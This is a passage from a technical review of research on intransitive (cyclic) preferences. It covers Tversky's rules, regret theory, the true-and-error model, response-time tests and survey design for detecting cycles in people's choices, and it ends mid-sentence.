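In a second experiment, Tversky asked 36 students to choose between hypothetical college applicants described by bar charts of their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Fifteen students tended to ignore small differences in ability but not large ones. Tversky estimated how large a difference each of these 15 ignored, and gave each of them five new applicants spaced around that threshold. Over three repetitions, 30.7% of their triples were cyclic. The lexicographic semiorder predicted 30.2%, and the best-fitting transitive choice proportions predicted 19.9%. Because Tversky had screened these students too, the figures do not show how many people use the rule.

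### Weighing the differences

The lexicographic semiorder is an extreme rule, because the employer in the example would not hire a slightly less experienced applicant who was four points more intelligent any more readily than one who was far less experienced. Tversky proposed a more general rule, the additive difference model, in which every attribute counts. The respondent chooses x over y if

φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + φ₂(u₂(x) − u₂(y)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)) > 0.

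Here uᵢ(x) is the value she places on x's level of attribute i, and the function φᵢ turns a difference on that attribute into an advantage or disadvantage. An advantage counts as much as a disadvantage of the same size, so φᵢ(−d) = −φᵢ(d). The lexicographic semiorder is a limiting case in which φ for the most important attribute is zero up to the threshold and then jumps.

If every φ is linear, we can absorb its slope into the values and rearrange the sum as u(x) − u(y), where u adds up an option's values on all its attributes. The respondent then behaves as if she had scored each option separately, and her choices must be transitive. Tversky proved how far φ can depart from this without allowing cycles:

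- With one attribute, choices are always transitive.
- With two attributes, they are transitive if and only if both functions have the same shape, so that φ₁(d) = φ₂(td) for some positive number t.
- With three or more attributes, they are transitive if and only if every φ is linear.

The condition for two attributes is weaker because there is only one trade-off to make. If x is better by d₁ on the first attribute and worse by d₂ on the second, the respondent chooses x when φ₁(d₁) is greater than φ₂(d₂). If the functions have the same shape, she chooses x exactly when td₁ is greater than d₂, regardless of the curvature. With a third attribute, she must add two φ values, and the curvature affects their sum.

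The theorem covers every possible option, so a person with a slightly curved φ may never encounter a set of options that produces a cycle. But it implies that a respondent can consider every attribute of every option and still make choices that form a cycle.

People have good reasons to compare options this way. It is easier to judge the difference in intelligence between two applicants than to judge how much each applicant's intelligence and emotional stability are worth together. People can also ignore differences that roughly offset each other. For example, a house buyer might decide that one house's style makes up for the other's location, and then consider only whether the larger house is worth the extra money.

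### Regret and the most probable winner

Two well-known rules apply the same idea to gambles by treating each possible event as an attribute. Suppose that someone will draw a red, green or blue ball, each with probability 1/3, and that three gambles pay as follows:

| Gamble | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €40 | €40 | €20 |
| B | €20 | €50 | €30 |
| C | €30 | €30 | €40 |

Each gamble pays €33.33 on average. A pays €20 more than B if the ball is red, and €10 less if it is green or blue. Similarly, B pays €20 more than C for one colour and €10 less for the other two, and C compares with A in the same way.

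According to regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden and, independently, David Bell published in 1982, people anticipate how they would feel on learning that the other gamble would have paid more. In the notation of Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, a person finds gamble x at least as good as gamble y if

p₁Q(u(x₁) − u(y₁)) + … + pₙQ(u(xₙ) − u(yₙ)) ≥ 0,

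where pⱼ is the probability of event j, and xⱼ and yⱼ are what the gambles pay if it happens. If Q is linear, this is expected utility. A person is regret averse if Q is convex for positive differences, so that one large difference counts for more than two differences of half the size. If Q squares the differences and utility is simply money, A's advantage over B counts as 400 and its two disadvantages as 100 each. She therefore chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A.

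Someone who picks the most probable winner, the gamble more likely to pay the larger amount, chooses in the opposite direction. B pays more than A on two of the three colours, as does C compared with B, and A compared with C. She ignores the size of each difference, so her Q takes only the values 1, 0 and −1. Counting wins would also produce the cycle that Müller-Trede and his co-authors found with invented sound systems, since each system beat another on two of three attributes. Some of their participants may have been doing this instead of inferring what a normal value was.

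Regret cycles occur only among closely matched gambles. Squaring differences is a strong form of regret aversion, but adding €2.43 to each of A's payments is enough to make the respondent who squares them choose A over C as well as over B, which removes the cycle.

### Looking for regret cycles

Loomes, Chris Starmer and Sugden tested regret theory in 1991 by comparing how often people produced the predicted cycle with how often they produced its reverse. They reasoned that people with transitive preferences who chose at random between equally good gambles would produce both cycles equally often. An excess of the predicted cycle would therefore support the theory.

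Barry Sopher and Gary Gigliotti replied in 1993 that errors do not have to produce the two cycles equally often. They were right, since even errors at a fixed rate produce one cycle more often than the other. Sopher and Gigliotti analysed Loomes, Starmer and Sugden's data together with data from their own experiment, and found both consistent with transitive preferences and random error. However, as *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* points out, they had to allow error rates above 25%.

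A slip rate of 25% is high. People would reverse 37.5% of their answers to repeated questions, but they reversed only 10% to 24% in the four experiments that Spicer and colleagues compared. Closely matched gambles do produce more reversals than average, so the explanation is possible, but confirming it would require asking people about the same gambles more than once.

The test was also too easy for regret theory to pass, because the predicted cycle could be extremely rare and still be more common than its reverse. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* suggests requiring that at least half of respondents produce the predicted cycle. Regret theory decisively fails this test in all 24 conditions of the 1991 paper and a 1992 paper by Loomes and Taylor. But this requirement is too strict. If a fifth of people were regret averse, the theory would still fail,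 yet it would matter to anyone estimating those people's utilities.

Baillon and colleagues tried to test regret theory under more favorable conditions. If people value money differently, gambles that produce a cycle in one person's choices may not produce one in another's. The researchers therefore measured how each of 54 students in Rotterdam valued money and built the gambles from each student's answers.

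They began with two fixed amounts of money and a starting amount x₀. They then looked for an amount x₁ that made the student indifferent between a gamble paying x₁ or the smaller fixed amount and a gamble paying x₀ or the larger one. The step from x₀ to x₁ therefore made up exactly for the difference between the fixed amounts. Repeating the procedure from x₁ gave x₂, and so on up to x₅. All five steps made up for the same loss, so they were equally valuable to that student. Replacing €20 with x₂, €30 with x₃, €40 with x₄ and €50 with x₅ gives the student's own version of the gambles in the table above. Any convexity in Q should then produce the cycle.

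The students produced only a few cycles. Their choices departed from expected utility, but prospect theory predicted them better than regret theory or a model based on the similarity of the options. Under prospect theory, a person can weight the outcomes within a gamble unevenly but values each gamble separately, so their preferences cannot form cycles.

This is good evidence against strong regret aversion, which should have been detectable even with somewhat inaccurate measurements, but weaker evidence against mild regret. Baillon and colleagues illustrate the advantage of tailoring with the example of someone whose Q raises differences to the power of 1.05. Adding 22 cents to each of A's payments in the table would remove this person's cycle. With steps of €10, the experimenters would have to match the gambles to within about 2% of a step, and few people's indifference points are that precise.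 But an analyst can usually ignore such fragile cycles, because a utility function that treated the three gambles as equally good would be wrong by only a few cents.

### Lotteries designed to produce cycles

The most-probable-winner rule can also produce cycles when the gambles depend on separate draws. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, describe a fund manager who will reward whichever broker picks the better-performing portfolio. Portfolio A yields $4 million with probability 2/3 and otherwise $1 million. B yields $3 million for certain. C yields $5 million with probability 1/3 and otherwise $2 million. A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 2/3. But C beats A with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3) = 5/9, because C wins whenever it yields $5 million, and also when it yields $2 million and A yields $1 million. Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła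 described this kind of paradox in 1959.

Butler and Pogrebna used the paradox to design 11 sets of three lotteries, and asked 100 students at the University of Warwick to choose from every pair twice, with other tasks in between. One set stood out:

| Lottery | Three equally likely prizes | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 | £11.00 |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 | £10.00 |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 | £12.33 |

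With this set, 59% of the students produced a cycle the first time and 60% the second, and 26% produced the same cycle both times. In the other ten sets, between 4% and 35% produced a cycle on either occasion, and between 1% and 17% repeated it.

Randomly changing rankings cannot easily explain cycle rates near 60%. If a respondent draws a new ranking before every question, she produces a cycle in either direction at most a third of the time. Butler and Pogrebna put the limit for errors around a fixed ranking at 25%, but this holds only if the choice proportions satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Without that condition, a respondent who always answers two questions correctly but guesses the third produces a cycle half the time, and the same cycle twice a quarter of the time. The observed figures are slightly above both of these limits.

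Still, most of these students may not have had settled circular preferences. The most common cycle was Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z, the opposite of what the most-probable-winner rule predicts. Butler and Pogrebna had expected that their lotteries might produce cycles in both directions, but no single rule would then explain the result. Eight students chose in a circle both times but in opposite directions, so they changed all three answers. Another set of lotteries had almost the same prizes (£15, £15 and £6, then a certain £11, then £28, £6 and £6), but only 23% and 21% of students produced a cycle. A rule based on the prizes would have to be remarkably sensitive to small changes in them to explain such different results. Birnbaum has since reanalysed the data with a model that estimates error rates from the repeated choices.

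### Thresholds or trade-offs

Tversky's own results fit both of his rules. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, compared the two on his data and on four later experiments that used versions of the same five gambles. In their version of the additive difference model, the log-odds of choosing the larger prize change in a straight line with the number of places between the gambles. In their threshold model, the respondent chooses the larger prize with one probability below the threshold and another above it. For Tversky's first student, the two models give:

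| Places apart | Observed share choosing the larger prize | Threshold model | Straight-line model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 74% | 82% |
| 2 | 65% | 74% | 64% |
| 3 | 42.5% | 33% | 40% |
| 4 | 15% | 33% | 20% |

The straight-line model clearly does better, with two parameters instead of three. Ranyard and colleagues identified 41 people who seemed to have cyclic preferences, because their choices strongly supported a model with a majority cycle. The straight-line model was better for 31 of them and the threshold model for 4, and the comparison was undecided for 6. Ranyard and colleagues conclude that most of these people weighed chances against prizes instead of ignoring small differences.

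However, their threshold model assumes that a person's threshold is fixed. If the first student's threshold varied from one choice to the next, he would ignore a difference of one place most of the time, two places less often, and four places rarely. His choice proportions would then decline gradually, as they did. The comparison is therefore evidence against a fixed threshold, but it cannot show whether he was making trade-offs.

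The new analysis also strengthens the case that Tversky's students had cyclic preferences. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne found that one of the eight students significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. With more accurate methods, the number rises to three. For the first student, a Bayesian comparison favoured the straight-line model over the mixture of rankings by about 14,000 to 1, although the mixture had passed an ordinary test of fit. Part of this advantage arises because the straight-line model has only two parameters and was designed for these gambles, whereas the mixture allows any combination of 120 rankings. A mixture of a few well-chosen rankings might have done much better.

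Estimates of how common such people are vary widely. Tversky and one of the later experimenters screened their participants, but in the three unscreened samples a model with a majority cycle had the strongest support for 31 of 77 people. Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated that only 1% to 6% of people had a cyclic preference among three of the same gambles. Much of the difference probably comes from how people were classified. Ranyard and colleagues counted a person as intransitive if her best-fitting curve crossed one half at any distance between one and four places. Someone who chose the larger prize 60% of the time from neighbouring pairs and 48% from the extreme pair would meet this criterion, although her true proportions might never drop below one half. Choosing from the same ten pairs up to 20 times may also encourage people to adopt a simple rule that they would not use in a short survey.

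Even so, the pattern is not just noise. Ranyard and colleagues used the same people's other choices, such as those from a preliminary session or a round under time pressure, to predict who would have a majority cycle. The Bayesian analysis strongly supported a model with such a cycle for 20 of the 29 people they predicted would have one, and for only 5 of the other 31.

### How the display affects transitivity

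If cycles come from comparing options one attribute at a time, a display that makes this harder should reduce them, as Tversky expected in 1969. He thought voters in an election campaign would be more likely to form an overall opinion of each candidate if each appeared alone and set out all his views, and more likely to compare the candidates issue by issue if they took turns on each issue.

*Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments that support him, including a preregistered replication. People differed widely, but they satisfied transitivity much more often when the display helped them evaluate each option as a whole. Two simple heuristics explained the remaining violations. *Violations of choice transitivity depend on "within-attribute" vs. "within-alternative" processes* (2023), apparently an earlier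 account of the same work, describes the comparison more fully. Students saw the same information grouped either by option or by attribute, and violated transitivity more often when it was grouped by attribute.

This is some of the best evidence that comparing options attribute by attribute causes cycles, because only the arrangement of the information changed. The researchers used Regenwetter's method to test for violations of the triangle inequalities. If grouping by attribute simply confused people and pushed every choice proportion towards one half, such violations would be less likely.

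A survey designer who wants fewer cycles can therefore describe each option in its own block of text instead of lining up the attributes in a table. The resulting ranking may not be closer to what respondents want, because someone who reads separate blocks may overlook a difference she would have cared about if she had seen the figures side by side.

### Mistakes and reasonable shortcuts

Small differences in intelligence scores may be due to chance, but this only justifies giving every difference less weight, not ignoring the small ones as Tversky's employer does. A gap of two points is still some evidence that one applicant is more intelligent, and a gap of four points is about twice as much evidence. An employer who reduced the weight of every gap by the same proportion would have a linear φ and no cycles. Ignoring gaps below a threshold can only be justified by the effort it saves.

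It also makes the outcome depend on the order of comparison, which is a separate problem from money pumps. Suppose the employer prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and fills the post by comparing two applicants and then comparing the winner with the third. The applicant left out of the first comparison always gets the job. If the employer starts with X and Y, X wins and then loses to Z. If she starts with Y and Z, Y wins and then loses to X.

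People may never notice such a cycle outside an experiment. Tversky imagined a man who intends to buy the simplest version of a car for $2,089. The salesman offers him power steering, then a radio for $47, then power brakes for $64, and each time the extra cost seems negligible beside the price of the car. The bill reaches $2,593, and he realizes he would rather have the simplest car than pay $504 for the extras. Most buyers never compare the final car with the simplest one, because they have already rejected the simplest one.

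Circular choices are easier to defend when the value of an option depends on the one rejected. The broker in Butler and Pogrebna's example wants to beat a rival, so his chance of success from choosing A depends on whether the alternative is B or C. His preference for a higher chance of winning is transitive. A regret-averse person can similarly argue that winning €20 is worse when she knows the other gamble would have paid €40. Her argument works only if she expects to find out what she missed, and respondents choosing between hypothetical options usually have no reason to expect that.

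Respondents seem to endorse both transitivity and rules that violate it. When Tversky showed one student that his choices between applicants formed cycles, the student replied, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." But when Tversky explained the lexicographic semiorder, the student called it a reasonable way to choose and said he had probably made some decisions like that. Kenneth MacCrimmon's 1965 dissertation on business executives, which Tversky cites, found that people tend to revise their choices to be transitive once someone points out a cycle. This suggests that many would regard the cycle as a mistake, although they may also have wanted to look consistent to the experimenter.

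## Tests that separate error from intransitive preference

Slips, changing rankings and settled circular preferences can all produce the same choice proportions, so researchers need other data to tell them apart. They have tried using the combination of answers a respondent gives in one sitting and how quickly she gives each one.

### Asking every question twice

The true-and-error model uses combinations of answers. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum and his co-authors developed it from a model that Lichtenstein and Slovic used in 1971 to check whether reversals between choices and bids were real. The respondent answers every question twice in a short session, with other questions in between. The model assumes that her true preferences may change between sessions but not during one, so if she answers the same question differently within a session, one of the two answers must be a mistake.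 It also assumes that one mistake does not make another more likely.

Start with one pair, X and Y. If she truly prefers X in a share p of sessions, and answers wrongly with probability e, then

P(X twice) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

P(one of each) = 2e(1 − e)

P(Y twice) = pe² + (1 − p)(1 − e)².

Suppose she picks X twice in 65% of sessions, Y twice in 17%, and one of each in 18%. The reversals give an error rate of 10%, and the first equation then gives p = 80%. She chooses X only 74% of the time, because errors move that proportion towards one half. The model also implies that she switches from X to Y as often as from Y to X, so researchers can check whether it fits.

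With three options there are three pairs, so her true preferences can take eight patterns: six rankings and two cycles. She answers six questions per session, which allows 64 combinations of answers. Let r be the pattern of her first answers and s the pattern of her second answers. The probability of seeing both is

P(r, s) = Σₜ pₜ f₁(t) f₂(t) f₃(t).

The sum runs over the eight true patterns, and pₜ is the share of sessions in which she holds pattern t. Each pair i has its own error rate eᵢ. The factor fᵢ(t) is (1 − eᵢ)² if both her answers about that pair agree with t, eᵢ(1 − eᵢ) if only one does, and eᵢ² if neither does. Over n sessions, the likelihood is

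L = P(r₁, s₁) × P(r₂, s₂) × … × P(rₙ, sₙ).

A computer finds the shares and error rates that maximize L, then repeats the search with the shares of both cycles fixed at zero. The test statistic is twice the drop in log L. With enough sessions, a value above 9.21 rejects transitivity at the 1% level. The test allows her ranking to change between sessions and some pairs to be harder than others, so neither should cause a rejection.

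Most of the information comes from repeated cycles, as two imaginary respondents show:

| | Errors only | Some true cycles |
|---|---|---|
| True preferences | Always X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z in 90% of sessions, X over Y over Z over X in 10% |
| Error rate on every pair | 15% | 5% |
| Reverses a given answer within a session | 26% | 10% |
| First answers form a cycle | 13% | 13% |
| First and second answers form the same cycle | 1.2% | 7.5% |

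Someone who asked each question only once would see equally many cycles from both respondents. The second respondent repeats her cycles six times as often as the first and contradicts herself much less.

### How many people have true cycles

Birnbaum and Ulrich Schmidt used repeated questions to look for cycles among gambles in 2008 and 2010, and found that very few people repeated a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna, however, designed their lotteries to produce cycles. Their students answered every question twice, so Birnbaum could fit the true-and-error model to the data, and in 2020 he reported significant true cycles in four of the 11 sets. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) reports that 44% of the true patterns in those four sets were cycles. Three quarters of these cycles ran opposite to the direction that the most-probable-winner rule predicts. The four sets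 were the most extreme of the 11, so the 44% figure overstates how common cycles are, even among lotteries designed to produce them.

The model cannot easily explain the eight students who, in the set with the most cycles, made cyclic choices both times but in opposite directions. If a student's preferences stayed the same and their errors were independent, the chance of this is at most 1 in 32, which is the chance for someone who tosses a coin for every answer. With error rates of 20%, it is below 1%. Some students probably changed their preferences, or their way of choosing, during the experiment.

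To study individuals, Birnbaum gave the same four sets to 24 students in 30 short online sessions, which they completed within two hours. Each pair appeared twice per session, or 60 times in all. He excluded two students whose repeated choices matched only about half the time. For 20 of the remaining 22, the most common true pattern was a ranking. However, seven showed significant evidence of a true cycle in at least one set at least part of the time, and 14 showed evidence of changing preferences. Cycles made up about 14% of all true patterns.

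One of the seven had the same cyclic preferences an estimated 95% of the time. Another made cyclic choices on 110 of 120 occasions in two of the sets, but ranked the gambles by expected value on 113 of 120 occasions in the other two. Such regular behaviour is hard to explain as error.

A third student mostly gave rankings for 21 sessions, then gave the same cycle for every set, both times, in the last eight. The screen showed each gamble's three prizes in coloured columns, so this student may have discovered the shortcut of counting the columns each gamble won. Tests that use only choice proportions would miss the change. In the first set, the student chose Y over X 55% of the time, X over Z 67% of the time and Y over Z every time, which fits the ranking Y, X, Z and easily meets the triangle inequality.

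People can also produce consistent rankings by using shortcuts. Birnbaum included check questions in which one gamble paid at least as much as the other whatever happened. Two students who repeated their answers 99% of the time chose the worse gamble in all 60 checks, such as a certain $8 over equal chances of $8, $9 and $10. They seem to have looked for the safer gamble without comparing the prizes. Their choices were transitive, but a utility function fitted to those choices would imply that the students prefer less money.

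Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, then tested 220 students, who judged each pair four times. He allowed two error rates per pair, one for students who truly preferred the first option and one for those who truly preferred the second. Only about 3% of the true patterns were cycles. The experiment's shorter length may partly explain the low rate, since some students in the 30-session study began to choose in cycles only after many sessions. But Butler and Pogrebna's experiment was also short, and it produced the highest rate of the three. Because Birnbaum's 2023 study had ten times as many people as the 30-session study, its 3% is probably the best guide to what a short survey would find, even with options designed to produce cycles.

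Reanalysis with the model has also confirmed some earlier findings. According to Birnbaum, Müller-Trede reanalysed his first experiment with invented sound systems and found significant true cycles in five of 22 participants, the same five who had significantly violated the triangle inequality.

### Independent answers or independent errors

Regenwetter and colleagues argue that any claim that an individual violates transitivity "requires evidence beyond a reasonable doubt". Their test of the triangle inequality treats every answer as an independent draw from an unchanging mixture of rankings. Birnbaum's true-and-error model requires only the errors to be independent. Suppose someone truly prefers X in half her sessions and Y in the other half, and makes mistakes 10% of the time. Overall, she chooses X half the time. If her answers were independent, she would give the same answer twice in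 a session 50% of the time, but under the true-and-error model she does so 82% of the time.

The evidence favours Birnbaum on this point. In his 30-session experiment, students reversed 13.5% of their answers within sessions and 18.1% between sessions. Reversals were more common when the sessions were further apart for 21 of the 22 students, and the trend was significant for 15. Independent draws from a fixed mixture cannot produce such a trend.

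In 2012 Birnbaum reported that the 18 Illinois students had violated independence too, even though Regenwetter's team had put other gambles between the repetitions. Regenwetter and four co-authors replied that the false-alarm rate of Birnbaum's tests was unknown and that his results did not replicate within the same person. Birnbaum answered that the rate in their own simulations was 4.7% when his method gave 5%, which would make his tests slightly too cautious. He also found violations in other parts of the same experiment.

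His other objection is that unequal error rates can violate the triangle inequality, as they did for Si's respondent who found A and C hard to compare. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, adapt one of his examples, in which a person always ranks the options A, B, C. She makes mistakes 5% of the time when comparing A with B or B with C, but 25% of the time when comparing A with C. The left side of the inequality is then

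0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75 = 1.15.

With enough repetitions, Regenwetter's test would reject the mixture model for her, although she has one ranking and never changes it. Her answers form a cycle in 23% of rounds. The true-and-error model can attribute these cycles to error because she reverses 37.5% of her answers about A and C within a session. At the error rate this implies, she should give the same cycle twice in about 5% of sessions. She does, so the model can explain her answers without assuming that she has truly intransitive preferences.

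The same problem affects the recent experiments in *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice*, which used Regenwetter's test. Arranging the information by attribute may have made some pairs much more error-prone than others, and this alone could produce violations. Repeating the questions within a session would show whether it did.

But the true-and-error model can also find false cycles. Suppose Jim's adviser never makes mistakes but picks one of her three rankings at random before every question. She chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, and her answers are independent. The model has to treat all her reversals as errors, so it concludes that her preference is always cyclic and that a third of her answers are wrong. Birnbaum mentions simulations in which his test of transitivity stayed accurate even when preferences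 changed during a session. The test cannot be accurate here, because both explanations give the same probability to every combination of answers.

Researchers still disagree about how often a person's preferences change within a few minutes. For gambles, errors seem the better explanation of most reversals within a session, because people repeat their choices more consistently within a session than between sessions. For a choice between two restaurants, where the answer may depend on which meal the respondent remembers, it is more plausible that the preference itself changes each time the question is asked. The two tests have different weaknesses, so running both is worthwhile. If a respondent violates the triangle inequality and also repeats a cycle more often than her error rates predict, then neither unequal errors alone nor rankings that change from question to question alone can explain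 her choices.

### Using response times

Response times can show which of two options a respondent prefers on average, whatever the form of the noise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues extend this idea to preferences that may be cyclic. A slow choice probably came from a near tie, where a little noise can reverse the choice.

Let V be the strength of a respondent's preference for x over y, which varies from one occasion to the next. She chooses x when V is positive and y when it is negative, and she decides faster the further V is from zero. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues define her true preference by the average of V, which we can write as

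average V = ∫₀^∞ [P(V > s) − P(V < −s)] ds.

We cannot observe V. But choosing x with a strength above s is the same event as choosing x before some deadline t, and a greater strength corresponds to an earlier deadline. Suppose that for every deadline t,

P(she chooses x within time t) ≥ P(she chooses y within time t).

Then the integrand is never negative, so on average she cannot prefer y. If the inequality is strict for some t, she prefers x. The argument works for any noise distribution, symmetric or not.

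The method can also handle rankings that change. Jim's adviser ranks A one place above B on Mondays and Fridays, and B two places above A on Wednesdays. If she decides faster when the gap is larger, her fastest answers all favour B. B is therefore ahead at early deadlines, although she chooses A more often overall. The condition fails, so the method correctly reports no preference between A and B. It reports a cycle only if the condition holds for every pair in the cycle.

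Two participants in an experiment by Tobias Kalenscher and colleagues (2010) illustrate the difference between error and intransitive preference. Participants saw each pair of five gambles 20 times. The gambles ranged from a 29% chance of $500 to a 41% chance of $400.

| | Majority choices | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Subject 26 | First gamble over second (55%), second over third (80%), third over first (60%) | Not for the third and first gambles |
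| Subject 27 | Fifth gamble over fourth (65%), fourth over third (90%), third over fifth (60%) | For all three pairs |

Both people violate weak stochastic transitivity. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues classify the first person's cycle as inconclusive, because noise could explain it, and the second person's as a genuine cyclic preference.

They applied the method to everyone in that experiment and in another by Clintin Davis-Stober and co-authors (2015), which presented each pair 12 times in each of four conditions. They considered cycles of three or more options:

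| Average per person | Davis-Stober's 60 people | Kalenscher's 30 people |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs for which the method finds a preference | 57% | 77% |
| Possible cycles for which it finds every preference | 21% | 54% |
| Share of these in which the preferences are intransitive | 19% | 14% |
| Violations of weak stochastic transitivity that it confirms | 19% | 40% |

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain the confirmed cycles, and that the true number is probably higher. This is too confident, because the theorem is about a person's true probabilities, but they apply it to estimates from a small number of answers, without a significance test. Subject 27 chose the third gamble over the fifth 12 times out of 20, and someone choosing by coin toss would have a one in four chance of doing so at least that often.

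Chance alone can produce apparent cycles. Suppose a respondent tosses a coin for every answer and her speed has nothing to do with her choices. After 20 repetitions of each pair, one option will be level or ahead at every deadline for 35% of her pairs. The researchers smooth the response times first, which would change this figure somewhat. If this happens for all three pairs among three options, the apparent preferences form a cycle a quarter of the time. Few people choose entirely at random, but many find some pairs of options almost equally good. Some of the confirmed cycles must therefore be due to chance, and we cannot tell how many without a significance test.

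Response speed also may not reflect strength of preference closely enough. If Jim's adviser answered every question at the same speed, her more frequent choice would be ahead at every deadline, and the method would wrongly report a cycle. Someone who always takes the larger prize when the chances look similar might also answer quickly without caring much about the result. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that distracted people usually answer more slowly, and they found no significant difference between the first and second halves of the sessions. These points offer some reassurance about inattention but don't address the problem of people who follow quick rules.

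Other analyses of Kalenscher's data also suggest that some people have cyclic preferences, but their counts differ. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite one in which models that allow intransitivity best described the choices of 7 of the 30 people, and another in which a simplified additive difference model fitted the choices of 14 of them well.

### Verifying transitivity

Most tests assume that a respondent is transitive and look for evidence against it, so someone who answers few questions will usually pass. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead presents a test that assumes weak stochastic transitivity is violated, so a respondent passes only if the data are strong enough to rule out a violation.

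The test compares the best possible fit to the data with the best fit among choice probabilities that violate weak stochastic transitivity. Suppose a respondent's majority choices fit the ranking A, B, C. There are two ways to change her proportions just enough to produce a violation. One is to reduce P(A,C) to one half, and the other is to reduce both P(A,B) and P(B,C) to one half. If she chose an option in a proportion q of n repetitions, moving that proportion to one half worsens the fit by

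D(q) = 2n[q ln(2q) + (1 − q) ln(2(1 − q))].

The test statistic T is the smaller of the two changes, D(P(A,C)) and D(P(A,B)) + D(P(B,C)). With more than three options, T is the smallest value among all triples. Toyoda proves that, for large n, researchers who accept weak stochastic transitivity when T is above 4.23 will wrongly accept it at most 5% of the time, regardless of the number of options.

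Suppose the respondent answers each question 20 times, choosing A over B 14 times, B over C 14 times and A over C 15 times. Then T is 5.2 and she passes. If she chooses A over C only 14 times, T is 3.3 and she fails, although her majority choices still rank A above B and B above C. With three repetitions per pair nobody can pass, because T cannot exceed 4.16 even for someone who never contradicts herself.

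Toyoda's simulations use 100 to 900 repetitions per pair, far more than one person could complete in most surveys. However, we can calculate the error rate exactly for the hardest case according to his proof, in which the respondent is indifferent within two pairs and always makes the same choice from the third. With 20 repetitions, the test wrongly accepts weak stochastic transitivity 4.8% of the time, so it seems usable at that length. An earlier procedure by Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2021) requires every choice probability to differ from one half by a known margin. It wrongly accepted transitivity far more than 5% of the time when Toyoda simulated respondents with two tied pairs.

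Toyoda's test assumes independent answers, so Birnbaum's criticism applies to it too. The student who switched to a cycle near the end of Birnbaum's experiment would also pass, with a T of about 7 from 60 answers per pair in the first set of gambles. A pass therefore supports fitting an ordinal utility function to a respondent's majority choices, but does not show that she never had a cyclic preference. The Bradley–Terry model also requires strong stochastic transitivity, and Toyoda leaves a test of that for future work.

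### Designing a survey for these tests

A survey can test transitivity only if it includes closed triples, meaning all three pairs among the same three options. Surveys that draw pairs at random from a long list may contain none. If a survey uses 50 random pairs from 100 options, the expected number of closed triples is 0.16. Forty-eight questions would be enough to present every pair in eight closed triples twice.

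For the true-and-error model, each question should appear twice per session, with the positions of the options swapped the second time. Respondents who choose the same option both times in only half the cases or fewer may not be reading the questions. The number of sessions needed depends on whether the researcher is studying a group or an individual. Over 30 sessions, the two respondents in the first table would repeat a cycle 0.4 and 2.3 times on average, respectively. That is a modest difference after 180 questions about one triple. Over five sessions, both would usually repeat none. A researcher can therefore use a short survey to estimate how common true cycles are in a group, but can identify only those individuals who choose in a circle most of the time. The response-time method and Toyoda's test also need many repetitions, and 20 per pair is a reasonable minimum for both.

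The two appearances of a question should be far enough apart that the respondent does not remember her answer, but close enough that she is unlikely to have changed her mind. Ten or twenty questions from other triples would be a sensible gap. Longer gaps between sessions help to show whether preferences change, but they don't make the answers independent. Birnbaum and Bahra found strong dependence even when sessions were a week apart. The data should therefore record which session each answer came from. Reshuffling the questions for each session keeps the three questions of a triple from regularly appearing together.

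Online surveys can record response times at almost no cost. The clock should start when both options appear and stop when the respondent chooses. Since the time includes reading, the descriptions should be short and similar in length, or one pair will look harder than another only because it contains more words. In both experiments that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues analysed, people had up to four seconds to choose in some or all of the sessions, and they missed the limit about 1% of the time. Four seconds is enough for gambles with one prize and one probability, but not for medical treatments or public policies.

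Respondents also need a way to say that they are indifferent. Under forced choice, someone who likes X and Y equally may reverse half her answers. The true-and-error model will then estimate an error rate near 50% for that pair, and she has no true preference for it to identify. Adding "no preference" as a third answer solves this problem but makes some intransitive answers harder to interpret. Only 13 of the 27 possible answer patterns for three questions fit a ranking with ties. Six of the other 14 have two ties and one strict preference, such as A tied with B, B tied with C, and A over C. This may only mean that the respondent overlooked two small differences. It is simpler to make her choose first and then ask whether she would mind getting the other option instead. The forced choices remain suitable for all the tests, and the second question shows which reversals come from pairs she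 does not care about.

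## Fitting one utility function to conflicting answers

Standard statistical software lets an analyst fit a utility function without first running these tests. The usual method, maximum likelihood, finds the utilities that make the observed answers most probable. Such utilities often exist even when the answers form a cycle, so obtaining an estimate is not evidence that the respondent has a utility function.

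In the Bradley–Terry model, the quantity to maximize is

ln L = Σ [w(A,B) ln P(A,B) + w(B,A) ln P(B,A)].

The sum runs over all the pairs, w(A,B) is the number of times she chose A over B, and P(A,B) depends on the gap between the two utilities. Raising A's utility slightly changes ln L in proportion to the number of times she chose A minus the number of times the model predicts. At the maximum, the two numbers must therefore be equal for every option. With three options, and n(A,B) standing for the number of times A and B came up together, the condition for A is

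times she chose A = n(A,B) P(A,B) + n(A,C) P(A,C).

The fit therefore depends only on how often each pair came up and how often she chose each option in total. It makes no difference which options A beat, as long as its total number of wins is the same.

### A cycle that looks like indifference

Jim's adviser faced each pair 30 times and chose A over B, B over C, and C over A 20 times each. A won 20 times against B and 10 times against C, for 30 wins out of 60, as did the other two places in their own pairings. Equal utilities predict 15 wins in each pairing, or 30 in total for each place, so they meet the condition for all three. The best-fitting utilities are therefore equal, and the model predicts that she will choose each place 50% of the time, whatever the alternative.

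The standard measure of misfit compares the observed counts with the predicted ones:

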